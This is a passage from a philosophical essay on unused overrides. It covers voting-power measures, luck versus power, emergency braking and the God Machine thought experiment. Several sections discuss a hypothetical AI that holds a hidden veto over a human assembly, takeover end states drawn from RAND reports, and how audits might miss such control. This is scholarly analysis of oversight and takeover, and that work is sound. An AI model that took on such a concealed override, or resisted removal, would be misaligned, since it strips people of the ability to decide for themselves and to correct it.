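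A harder case is an AI that could impose either result but has decided to do whatever the majority wants. It would go along with Ann's switch, so in practice her vote still matters. She still scores 0 because the measure varies her choice while holding everyone else's fixed, including the AI's. An AI committed to majority rule and one opposed to it get the same score if they have the same powers. That is reasonable for measuring who holds power under a rule, but to know whether Ann's vote will affect the forest next week, you also need to know how the AI would respond to it.

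### Powerful or lucky

*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes the definitions of the political theorist Brian Barry, who wrote the 1980 article "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" For Barry, luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you try. Your power is greater the more opposition you can overcome. If Mexico's interests happen to be closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

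By these definitions, the world assembly was lucky but had no power over the reserve.

*Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a study of voting rules proposed for the European Union's Council of Ministers, turns Barry's idea into an exact equation. A voter's chance of success, meaning the result they voted for, equals their chance of getting it while pivotal plus their chance of getting it without being pivotal, which is luck. If all combinations of votes are equally likely, the chance of success is also (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the chance of being pivotal. Without an AI, Ann's *d* is 0.375, so her chance of success is (1 + 0.375)/2 = 0.6875, of which 0.6875 − 0.375 = 0.3125 is luck.

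The table gives her chances under each rule. The last row departs from equal likelihood by assuming that the AI always happens to want what the majority wants.

| Rule | Ann is pivotal | Ann succeeds by luck | Ann succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority, no AI | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 |
| AI may block B | 0.1875 | 0.4063 | 0.5938 |
| AI may impose either result | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI may impose either result, but always agrees with the majority | 0 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

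An AI that agrees with the majority takes away all of Ann's power, but she still wins every vote she would have won without it. *Success versus decisiveness* argues that voters have more reason to care about getting the result they voted for than about being crucial to it. On that view, Ann has little to complain about while the agreement lasts, but she has a reason to worry about how long it will last, since her chance of success would fall to 0.5 if the AI's preferences became independent of the majority's.

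Success rates also reveal an unfairness that the measure of power does not capture. When the AI may block only B, Ann's chance of being pivotal is 0.1875 whichever way she votes. But she gets her way in 27 of 32 combinations (84%) if she votes for A, and in only 11 of 32 (34%) if she votes for B. A farmer who wants the forest opened and a conservationist who wants it kept wild have equal power under this rule by the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, but the conservationist will win much more often.

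The political scientist Keith Dowding extended Barry's idea to whole groups. He argues that some people are *systematically lucky*, meaning that society is arranged so that they get what they want without having to act. He told the magazine New Philosopher that he got the idea partly from asking why post-war British governments of both parties so often did what farmers wanted. Farmers were only about 2% of voters, but food production mattered strategically, so the government already shared their interests. His other example is finance capitalists, who could intervene if they had to but mostly don't need to telephone anyone, because society already runs as they would like.

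Dowding counts a group as powerful if it can respond when someone challenges its interests, and as merely lucky if it can't. This test works well for the assembly. The AI could stop a vote to open the reserve, but the delegates could not protect the reserve if the AI came to want it mined. The delegates were therefore only lucky, while the AI was powerful and also lucky that they agreed with it.

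Lukes and Haglund think that "systematic luck" explains nothing and can conceal power. Luck ordinarily means chance or fate, and neither explains why the same people keep winning. Business owners can constrain governments just by running their businesses, because a government's chances of re-election depend on the economy. The powerful can also shape what other people want, through the media for example, whether or not they intend to. Lukes and Haglund therefore reject the assumption that power requires deliberate intervention, and they hold that failing to act can be an exercise of power.

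Dowding replies that luck is more than chance. Most people would say that someone who wins $1 million at odds of 1,000 to 1 is luckier than someone who wins $1,000 at odds of 10 million to 1. He also thinks it matters whether people act to preserve their advantages or the advantages persist without anyone's effort, because the remedies differ.

His point about remedies is good, but it makes Lukes and Haglund's question more pressing. Removing the override would give the delegates power if their agreement with the AI really is a coincidence. But if the AI wrote most of what they read about forests, it might have produced the agreement itself, and removing the override would not make them independent. Someone therefore has to check where the agreement came from before calling it luck.

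### Objections to counting pivotal votes

Abizadeh and Vetta object that the Penrose-Banzhaf measure gives non-pivotal voters no credit for results they helped to bring about. In a unanimous vote of three people, none is pivotal, yet it seems wrong to say that none of them exercised any power. Their alternative takes all the ways one member of the majority, including the voter being scored, could have switched sides without changing the result. The voter's score is the share of these cases in which that voter would have been pivotal. There are three ways to turn a 3–0 vote into a 2–1 vote, and each voter is pivotal in two of them, so each scores 2/3. For larger majorities, the calculation repeats until the majority is as small as it can be. If Ann and the four others all choose A, it stops when three A voters are left. Ann is one of them three times in five, so she scores 3/5.

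This improves on a measure that gives no power to any member of a unanimous majority, but it doesn't help people living under a full override. Abizadeh and Vetta require any reasonable measure to give zero power to a voter who is not pivotal in any combination of votes, and under a full override no one except the AI is ever pivotal. A vote can cause an outcome without making a difference to it, but their measure doesn't count such votes under a full override, because a voting rule specifies only which outcome follows from each combination of choices, not whether the AI had to act to bring it about.

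Individual scores are also a poor measure of what an electorate loses. With a million voters and no AI, each person's chance of being pivotal is about 0.0008. A full override reduces it to 0, a loss that hardly anyone would notice. But the million voters together have lost the ability to choose the result. Dowding makes a related point about people who are always in the majority. Each has one vote, like the people who always lose, and is lucky to share the preferences of so many others, but the group may still be powerful. To find out what a population loses from an override, we have to look at what groups can do.

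### Decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) take this approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, and describe a decision process by its decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle the outcome if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

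They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. For the five voters and the AI, the minimal decisive coalitions are as follows.

| Rule | Can secure A | Can secure B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority, no AI | Any three people | Any three people |
| AI may block B | Any three people, or the AI alone | Any three people together with the AI |
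| AI may impose either result | The AI alone | The AI alone |

The blocking rule is lopsided in a way that shows up when we look at coalitions, but not in Ann's single score of 0.1875. Three people can still keep the forest wild whatever the AI does, but even all five can't open it without the AI's consent.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI could change these coalitions. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people have decision-making roles. (The philosopher Adam Bales uses "disenfranchisement" more broadly, to mean humanity's lack of influence over the shape of civilisation.) In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power and so join the decisive groups. In *AI agenda control*, AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide.

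Agenda control can be very effective even when everyone keeps their vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) study a model in which an agenda setter makes a series of proposals, fitting each to the policy left in place by earlier votes. Although the voters are sophisticated and the setter can't commit herself to later proposals, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, that is, whenever all the participants are playing their best strategies against one another. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds when there are many possible policies, as when a legislature divides up money. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure would not capture this power, since it takes the two options in each vote as given.

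An AI's unused override is an example of AI enfranchisement, although an odd one. Every delegate keeps their seat, every proposal reaches the floor, and the AI never visibly joins the assembly. But no coalition can get the reserve opened unless the AI lets the vote stand.

### Has the end state already arrived?

Moon and Boudreaux's model includes an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They treat this state as irreversible and recommend tracking how close a society is to it. Under the third rule in the table, the AI alone is the only minimal coalition for both A and B. The definition doesn't require a coalition to have used its power, so a society that decides only this one question is already in the end state.

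For a real society, the answer depends on how far the override extends. An AI that guards one forest is not decisive for taxes or schools. An AI that could reverse any law might still fall short of the end state if people could switch it off, since they would then be decisive for at least one important choice. If the AI can also override attempts to remove it, it fully meets the definition, even if it has never reversed anything. A human dictator with the same powers would also meet it, because the definition doesn't specify who belongs to the last coalition.

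In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state would be hard to reverse. The AIs would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to govern, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. The second reason doesn't necessarily apply to an unused override. Delegates who debate and vote every week keep their skills and might be able to govern if the AI let them. The first reason would still be enough to keep them under the override, because the AI would have to agree to give it up.

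People might not notice that the AI could reverse the vote. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide an AI's decision-making authority is. The first indicator doesn't apply to the assembly, because the AI makes no recommendations. Even where an AI does make them, the override rate could mislead in either direction. People might often reject its advice while it kept the final say over everything important, or they might always follow its advice because it was good, yet remain free to stop. The second indicator would look excellent, since the delegates have all the time they want.

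The third indicator could detect the override, but only if the people measuring it include authority that the AI has never used. An inspector who looked for tasks the AI performs would find none. One who asked what the AI could do if it disagreed with the assembly would find that its authority on this question was unlimited. The coalition metrics have the same problem. If someone calculated them from the assembly's constitution, they would show only human majorities, which would easily meet the minimum levels of human participation that Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider for high-stakes decisions. The metrics are sound, but they have to be calculated from the rule actually in force, and in the simplest version of the story nobody in the assembly knows that rule.

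Moon and Boudreaux also recommend tracking the make-up of decisive coalitions over time, because gradual losses of control may never look catastrophic individually. That is sensible when institutions hand decisions to AI a few at a time. But an AI could gain the power to override the assembly all at once, when it first acquired enough machinery and money to enforce its wishes, and the assembly's votes would look the same afterwards.

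Their remaining proposal is to measure whether organisations could restore human decision-making. For an unused override, this is the most promising recommendation, because it measures what people could do rather than what they have been doing. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making, and such an audit could include a drill. The assembly might vote to open a small corner of the reserve and send in a survey team. If the AI turned the team back, the delegates would learn that it controls the forest. If it let the team through, they would learn only that it hadn't objected to opening that corner.

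## Emergency braking: an override already in use

Unlike the assembly's delegates, drivers of most new cars can find out what would override them. Automatic emergency braking takes over when a driver is about to hit something. On most journeys it does nothing, and few people would say that the car had been driving.

Cameras, radar or both monitor the road ahead, and a computer estimates whether the car is about to hit a vehicle or a pedestrian. If so, the car warns the driver with a light and a sound. If the driver still doesn't brake, the car brakes automatically. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a system that can also add force when the driver brakes too gently.

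Emergency braking seldom opposes anything the driver has chosen. A driver looking at her phone hasn't decided to hit the lorry in front, and the system mostly brakes when she would have decided to brake herself if she had been paying attention. Black and the assembly's AI, by contrast, are both ready to oppose a decision.

### Crashes and false alarms

*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matches equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 US states. The study, by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, estimates that automatic emergency braking reduced crashes into the vehicle in front by 49.1%, and those in which someone suffered a moderate or worse injury by 55.3%. The version that detects pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only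 8.5%.

The PARTS data showed which cars had the brake, but not whether it was switched on. Every car with the brake also had the warning, so some drivers presumably avoided a crash by braking when they heard it. The figures don't separate these cases from those in which the car braked by itself.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) finds that cars with automatic emergency braking are overrepresented in front-to-rear crashes that involve older drivers, curved roads or wintry surfaces. The braking may work less well in those situations, although PARTS didn't test this directly. Newer systems seem to be better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating in its tougher, higher-speed test.

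The car sometimes brakes for no reason. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022), the opening notice of a federal inquiry, lists 278 complaints about Honda Accords and CR-Vs. By April 2024, Newsday reported, the inquiry covered nearly three million Hondas, and NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints, 47 reports of crashes and 112 of injuries. That is roughly one complaint for every 2,300 cars, but it is a poor measure of the true rate, since many drivers never complain and some cars may have braked wrongly many times.

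Even with a recording of the incident, it can be hard to tell whether the car was wrong to brake. An engineer has to judge whether the driver would have hit something otherwise, and once the car has stopped, nobody can observe what she would have done.

### The rules in the United States and Europe

In 2024, NHTSA issued a standard that requires automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle and up to 45 for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries. The carmakers' trade association challenged it in court in January 2025, and the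 court put the case on hold the next month.

Large carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, an NHTSA press release of 24 November 2026, announces a proposal to move the deadline to September 2031. Almost all new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking, but in NHTSA's preliminary tests, 2025 models struggled to avoid collisions at high speed and in poor light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking. A safety group quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) called the delay unnecessary and said it would endanger road users.

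The European Union moved earlier. Its General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required emergency braking for vehicles ahead in every new car since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. It also requires that drivers be able to override the braking. They can switch the system off, but only when the car is stationary and through a complicated sequence of steps, and it comes back on the next time they start the car.

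### Who is driving?

There are four obvious reasons to say the driver is still driving: the brake has a narrow function, the conditions that trigger it are publicly known, she can often override it, and it serves an aim she shares. We can test each reason by imagining a car whose brake lacks that feature.

Suppose the car could correct any manoeuvre, not just brake in an emergency. The driver would then be in Sally's position in the driving-school car, and Sally still steers. So a person is the driver because she has guidance control, not because the brake is narrow. She would keep that control under any override that stayed idle and didn't frighten her. The brake's narrowness matters because it leaves the rest of the journey to her, including whether she goes to the seaside instead of to work.

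The trigger is only partly public. The US standard specifies some situations in which a car must brake, but not every situation in which it will, as the Honda owners found out. If the trigger were entirely secret and the brake never acted, the driver would drive exactly as before, but she couldn't choose a car without the brake or ask her government to change the rule. She couldn't complain either, because nobody would notice a secret brake that never acted. NHTSA investigated the Hondas because people noticed their cars braking.

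In many cars, the driver can cancel the braking by steering away or pressing the accelerator, but this ability is easy to overrate. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people need to be able to see what an automated process is doing, know how they could step in, and do so quickly and easily. In his example, a driver watching her car park itself sees a group of small children approaching and pauses the car until they have passed. A driver whose car brakes hard on an empty motorway has perhaps a second to realise that nothing is there and press the accelerator. Being able to switch the automatic braking off before she sets out may be more useful to her. If she could do neither, she would still be the driver, but she would have to put up with mistaken braking.

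Emergency braking also serves an aim the driver shares. Suppose a carmaker fits a brake that stops its cars from entering a rival's garage. The brake is narrow, the manual describes it, and a button cancels it. A driver who never wants to visit the rival will never notice it, and she is still driving. But this brake seems objectionable in a way that emergency braking isn't, mainly because it serves the carmaker's aim instead of hers.

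An AI can share people's aim and still leave them without control, as the assembly's AI does with the delegates. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. The delegates lack this control over the reserve, since keeping it wild is a foregone conclusion. The driver can set out for wherever she likes, and the brake makes her more likely to arrive. The paper also holds that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. The driver has a little less control over the pedals but more over whether she gets home safely.

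### Tracking and tracing

These reasons leave open how a machine should relate to the people who build and use it. Philosophers have tried to answer this with the idea of *meaningful human control*, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted humans to keep meaningful control over lethal force but had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed an account based on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control.

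Fischer and Ravizza require that the process behind a person's act respond to reasons and be the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of that process and adapt each requirement to the whole system.

Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief has to vary with the truth. Similarly, a system tracks people's reasons only if it would have behaved differently had those reasons differed in a way that mattered. They illustrate a failure with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A long run of correct answers therefore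 doesn't prove that a system is tracking the right thing.

Their *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think that only the commanders are responsible for using it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap. Emergency braking could produce a similar gap if engineers knew that it worked badly on ice and left drivers to cope, while drivers trusted it.

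An aircraft's collision avoidance system shows how people can have control before an emergency begins. Pilots normally defer to the system when they have only a split second to react, but they can override it, for example when the other plane's pilot has obviously overridden theirs. On van den Hoven's view, a pilot should check in advance that the cockpit will allow them to do what they ought to do. If the pilot skips the check and then can't avoid a collision, we can trace responsibility back to that earlier failure. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. The same reasoning applies to emergency braking, since a driver can learn about the brake before a journey much more easily than she can override it during a skid.

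If we count the machine as part of the process, an override can also take away control without being used. When Fischer asks whether Jones responds to reasons, he assumes that Black doesn't intervene. But if we ask whether the assembly and its AI together respond to the delegates' reasons, we have to include what the AI would do. It would keep the forest wild however good the delegates' reasons for opening it were, so the combined system doesn't respond to those reasons. Each delegate can therefore have guidance control over her vote even though the assembly lacks meaningful control over the forest.

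### Whose reasons?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later applied the tracking condition to dual-mode vehicles, which switch between human and machine driving. They ordered reasons by how directly each one affects what the vehicle does, from a driver's intention to turn, to her plan for the journey, to society's traffic rules. On this approach, a car in automatic mode can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is touching the wheel, provided it responds to the right people's reasons.

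The original account doesn't specify whose reasons those are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, and they count those of designers, legislators and others as well as the user's. They sensibly think an automated car should follow the traffic rules rather than a driver's peculiar interpretation of them, but this means a car can be under meaningful human control without being under its driver's control. The brake that keeps cars out of a rival's garage could satisfy both conditions, because it tracks the carmaker's reasons and the carmaker understands it. If an engineer built the assembly's AI to enforce her own wishes about the forest, understood how it worked and accepted the blame, she could argue that the reserve was under meaningful human control, even though the delegates couldn't open it.

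Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that meaningful human control doesn't make a system good. They even apply the term to a commander who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon in an unlawful attack. This broad use of the term is reasonable if the aim is to find someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't help the people the system overrides.

Another difficulty is that a person's "reasons" can mean either what moves them or what they ought to take into account. A furious driver who accelerates towards a parked car is moved by anger, but he ought to stop. A brake that intervenes tracks what he ought to do and overrides what moves him. This seems right for a crash, where nearly everyone agrees about what the driver ought to do. It would be much more worrying if a machine overrode an assembly based on some view of what the assembly ought to want.

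Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also don't specify how reliably a system must respond, because they think this depends on the context. They don't say whether a brake that prevents about half of front-to-rear crashes, but few crashes with pedestrians, tracks human reasons well enough.

### A broad, secret or permanent brake

An override that did more than prevent crashes would probably serve some aims that the driver doesn't share. Almost everyone wants to avoid a crash, but few drivers would agree with a carmaker about every speed, route and destination.

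If the brake were kept secret, its trigger would no longer be public, and the driver couldn't overrule it because she wouldn't know there was anything to cancel or switch off. The brake might still be narrow and serve her aims, and an engineer might still satisfy the tracing condition, but the driver couldn't check any of this.

Even if drivers could not switch off or cancel the brake, it could stay narrow, public and useful. Many drivers would probably accept that, and the European rule already makes switching it off a nuisance. People would also still have some collective ways to contest it. Carmakers have taken the US standard to court, safety groups have objected to the delay, and NHTSA can seek a recall of cars that brake for no reason. A broad override that nobody could switch off might also be able to block such lawsuits, new rules and recalls.

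## The God Machine: a computer that blocks only grave wrongs

In *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine* (2012), the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a computer that would let people make their own moral mistakes unless they were about to do something terrible. The paper defends *moral enhancement*, the attempt to give people better moral motives, for example with drugs that strengthen sympathy or self-control. Critics had objected that this would take away people's freedom to do wrong. Savulescu and Persson disagreed, but they thought the God Machine would take away that freedom, and asked what would be so bad about living with it.

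### What the machine does

Savulescu and Persson's story takes place in 2050. Scientists have altered human embryos so that each neuron responds to light from outside and gives off a signal when it fires. A worldwide network collects the signals and sends them to a self-teaching computer called the God Machine. It monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and it can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing.

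The machine intervenes only to prevent great harm, injustice or grossly immoral behaviour. Suppose a man forms the intention to kill someone. Once it is inevitable that he will act on it, the machine changes his intention. To him it feels like an ordinary change of mind, which he credits to his moral education. The machine ignores small lies and infidelities. People disagreed about whether it should also stop adultery or cheating in exams, and the machine settled the matter when it decided to block only acts that would have sent someone to prison, after which the prisons closed.

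By 2050 the machine rarely acts, because moral enhancement has made people so altruistic and fair that they almost never choose to do serious wrong. They know the machine exists and suspect it intervenes, but nobody knows how often. Some people care so much about complete freedom that they undergo extra moral training and therapy to get rid of their wicked desires. According to Savulescu and Persson, these people remain completely free.

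### Who is in a Frankfurt case

The machine actually changes the would-be murderer's mind, so he is not in a Frankfurt case. He is in the position Jones would have been in if Black had intervened. Savulescu and Persson say he experiences a life of complete freedom although he isn't free.

Someone who never forms an intention that the machine would block is much more like Jones, because the machine never intervenes in her choices. She may have thought about killing her business partner and decided against it because it would be wrong, or the idea may never have occurred to her.

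But some people whom the machine leaves alone may be holding back because they expect it to intervene. A man who would like to kill his business partner might make no plan because he expects that the machine would only change his mind. If many people were like him, the machine would seldom act even in a society no more virtuous than ours.

It also matters when the machine intervenes. In the 2012 story, it waits until someone has formed an intention. Savulescu and Persson note that people are therefore still free to *choose* to do terrible things, though they can't carry out the choice. This makes them more like Locke's man in the locked room than like Jones. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu 2016) describes a machine that acts either when someone is about to decide on such an act or immediately afterwards. Only a machine that always acted before the decision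 would leave people in Jones's position, and it would again need a reliable sign of what they were about to decide. A machine that can change a mind in nanoseconds has little need to predict a decision, because it can wait until the person has made one.

Waiting until the murder is *inevitable* is harder. If people's choices are undetermined, a man who intends to kill might relent at any point before he pulls the trigger, so the machine would have to stop some people who would have changed their minds.

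### The case for the machine

Savulescu and Persson make separate claims about people the machine leaves alone and people it stops. In 2012 they said that people can still choose autonomously to be moral, because the machine doesn't interfere with acceptable choices. They argued for this more fully in 2016, using an example from their book *Unfit for the Future*, in which a "freaky mechanism" in your brain would have forced you to make the right decision if you had been about to make a wrong one. This applies Frankfurt's argument to praise. People whom the God Machine leaves alone can decide for the same reasons as they would without it, so they can act as freely and deserve as much credit.

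That argument doesn't cover the man who makes no plan because he knows about the machine. For everyone else, the argument is as good as Frankfurt's and has the same limit, since Persson and Savulescu say that the mechanism leaves you unable to decide to do wrong.

They claim that when the machine stops someone, the loss of freedom is worth it. The law already forbids murder, and the machine makes it impossible. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes them as writing that this loss, if it is one, "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims". They cite John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use power over people against their will to prevent harm to others. They also think it kinder to change a would-be murderer's mind than to imprison him for life after he has killed someone.

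Some people might connect themselves to the machine voluntarily, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Savulescu and Persson think this could express a person's autonomy. They would connect children without asking and let them disconnect as adults. But criminals would be unlikely to volunteer, so eliminating serious crime would mean connecting some adults by force.

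This is a strong argument for changing the mind of a man about to commit murder, but a weaker one for reading everybody's thoughts, because Mill's principle concerns people who would harm others, and most people under the machine never would.

### The freedom to fall

Savulescu and Persson wanted to test an objection that the philosopher John Harris raised in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He takes it from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris thinks the ability to do right has no moral worth without the freedom to do wrong. He wants people to avoid terrible acts because they understand the reasons against them, and he fears that biomedical methods would just make such acts impossible.

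In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) finds the objection ambiguous, because the freedom to fall could mean the freedom to do wrong or the freedom to choose to do it. The 2012 machine takes away only the freedom to do wrong, at least until it changes the person's mind. Pugh suggests that an Aristotelian reading might let Harris answer the God Machine example, but Harris would still have to explain why this freedom is worth more than getting people to behave morally.

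In *How to Be Good*, Harris compared the machine's subjects to Locke's man, who isn't free to leave his locked room. Persson and Savulescu agree that he can't leave, but say he still *stays* freely. They add a version in which you don't know whether the door is locked. You could check, but you don't bother, because you want to stay anyway. You freely refrained from checking, so they think you must also be staying freely. It would be peculiar, they say, if whether you stayed freely depended on a fact you had freely chosen not to find out.

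This argument is persuasive about staying, but it doesn't show that the lock takes nothing away. A person who freely decides to stay may still be unable to leave.

Harris also argued that their view would refute the maxim that "ought" implies "can". Persson and Savulescu reply that it could be your duty to stay in the room, which you can do, even if you can't leave. The reply suits the God Machine particularly well. Lockie used the same maxim to excuse Joe, the tax cheat, because a device had left him unable to choose honestly. The God Machine never forces anyone to do wrong. It only rules out terrible acts, so nobody can complain that it stopped them from doing their duty. (A general who thought he had a duty to kill innocent people might disagree.)

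Harris also objected that the machine would prevent people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion, and that whatever someone might learn from torturing a child isn't worth the child's suffering. Harris compared living under the machine to selling yourself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu prefer to compare it to living under laws, though they admit that the machine goes further, since people can break a law.

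### Passports, pills and Italian

Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, responded with examples of people who lose a freedom and never find out. In one, the authorities cancel your passport without telling you. You are proud of the passport and find it reassuring, but you never try to travel. In another, seriously ill people save up painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to. The God Machine secretly replaces the drugs with sugar pills, and the people die naturally without ever taking them. In a third, the machine dislikes Italian and erases your ability to speak it while you sleep, but you never have occasion to use it. Harris thinks it would be odd to say that none of these people had lost anything.

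He is right about that, but Persson and Savulescu don't need to deny it. They say that the freaky mechanism removes your ability to decide to do wrong even though it never acts, so they aren't claiming that people lose an ability only when they try to use it.

Most people have good reasons to want to be able to travel, to speak Italian, or to decide when to die. It is much less clear that anyone has a good reason to want the ability to commit murder, which the God Machine removes. The examples show that people can lose something from a restriction that is never used, but the loss seems to depend on what is restricted. To show that the God Machine's law-abiding subjects lose something, Harris must also claim that being able to do terrible things is valuable in itself.

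The philosopher Michael Hauskeller defends a claim of this kind, using what he calls the Little Alex problem. Alex is the violent teenager in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. The state conditions him to feel sick whenever he thinks of violence, and the prison chaplain wonders whether a man who chooses to be bad might be better than one who has goodness forced on him. Hauskeller accepts the paradoxical conclusion that a world where people are free to do evil, and sometimes do it, can be better than one where nobody is able to.

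In a reply to Hauskeller, John Danaher doubts that moral freedom is good in itself. He thinks it works more like a catalyst, making good acts better and bad acts worse. If Danaher is right, a murderer's freedom doesn't make up for any of the harm he does, because a free murder is worse than an unfree one. Freedom would still make good acts better, but if Frankfurt is right, people whom the God Machine leaves alone still do good acts freely.

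Alex is also a poor model for those people. His treatment acts on him every time he has a violent thought, and he behaves well only to avoid feeling sick. The chaplain's worry applies to the would-be murderer whose mind the machine changes. If doctors had fitted Alex with a device that would make him sick whenever he had a violent thought, but he had grown up gentle and the device had never acted, it would be hard to say that anyone had forced goodness on him.

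### Did Persson and Savulescu change their minds?

Harris accuses Persson and Savulescu of contradicting themselves. In 2008 they argued that moral enhancement would have to be powerful enough to ensure that nobody used weapons of mass destruction, and that it should be compulsory if safe. By 2016, Harris says, they wanted only to improve people's motives, yet they still defended a machine that controls what people do.

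Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Enharrisment*, reply that the God Machine is not a form of moral enhancement, which improves people and need not undermine their freedom. The God Machine does undermine freedom, but they argue that it might still be justified because freedom has to be balanced against other values, such as well-being.

The 2012 paper mostly supports them. It already says that the machine isn't a form of moral enhancement, because it only stops people from acting immorally, and the conclusion says that such a machine would subject people to an alien will. Savulescu and Persson illustrate the contrast with an Oxford mathematician who walks past the same beggar every day and looks away. He starts taking a drug that makes him more sympathetic, notices how much she is suffering and gives her an apple. The drug has helped him to respond to a reason he already had. The God Machine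 doesn't give a would-be murderer a better understanding of why he shouldn't kill. It replaces his intention with another one. (The paper is not perfectly consistent, since at one point it refers to people who oppose moral enhancement *by means of* the God Machine.)

The 2012 claim that the lovers of freedom keep their complete freedom fits less well. In 2016 Persson and Savulescu say that people under the machine's surveillance are not free to commit terrible acts, and they make no exception for people who have no wish to. The earlier claim makes sense only if complete freedom means that the machine never stops you from doing what you want. By that standard, a prisoner could become completely free by losing the desire to leave his cell. The 2016 statement therefore describes the machine better. The lovers of freedom act freely and have made sure that the machine will never interfere with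 them, but they have no more power to commit terrible acts than anybody else.

### Who controls the machine?

Robert Sparrow (2014), in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, thinks the argument about alternatives overlooks another kind of freedom, which is a relation between people. A teacher who shapes a child's moral character should be able to give reasons that the child could in principle question, and so treats the child as a potential equal. Someone who alters another person's brain treats that person as an object, and the only test is whether the alteration works. Sparrow thinks this difference matters even if the two methods leave the brain in exactly the same state.

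Sparrow's objection to the God Machine relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes. The machine changes people's motives only when they intend something terrible, but it could control any of their motives in the same way. Sparrow concludes that the machine takes away people's freedom altogether, not only their freedom to do grave wrong.

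In his reply to Hauskeller, Danaher distinguishes moral freedom, the freedom to choose between good and bad, from political freedom, which depends on how much power others have over you. Sparrow's argument concerns political freedom, so it gives no reason to think that people whom the machine leaves alone can't make free moral choices. For the same reason, showing that they can doesn't answer his argument.

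"Altogether" is too strong, though, if something reliably limits the machine to blocking a few terrible acts. The 2012 story sets no such limit, since the machine decides for itself which acts to block. Harris exploits this by imagining a machine that concludes that the eyes and the pleasures of the flesh lead people into temptation, and so engineers all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure.

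Persson and Savulescu later suggested that a democratically elected assembly could review the machine regularly and decide borderline cases. A permanent blacklist would include acts such as killing or torturing innocent people, and another permanent list would contain acts that the machine must allow. If members of the assembly were about to decide to change either list, the machine would stop them. Persson and Savulescu accept that this limits democracy, and point out that democracies make mistakes.

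The list of permitted acts partly answers Sparrow, because it is meant to stop anyone from extending the machine's control to the rest of people's lives. But the machine enforces both lists, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce them against the machine. The members would also have less control over their own decisions than the delegates in the world assembly, who can at least vote to open the reserve before the AI annuls the result. Under the God Machine, a member who began to favour removing an act from the blacklist would find that she had changed her mind, and would probably think she had been persuaded.

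### If nobody ever triggered it

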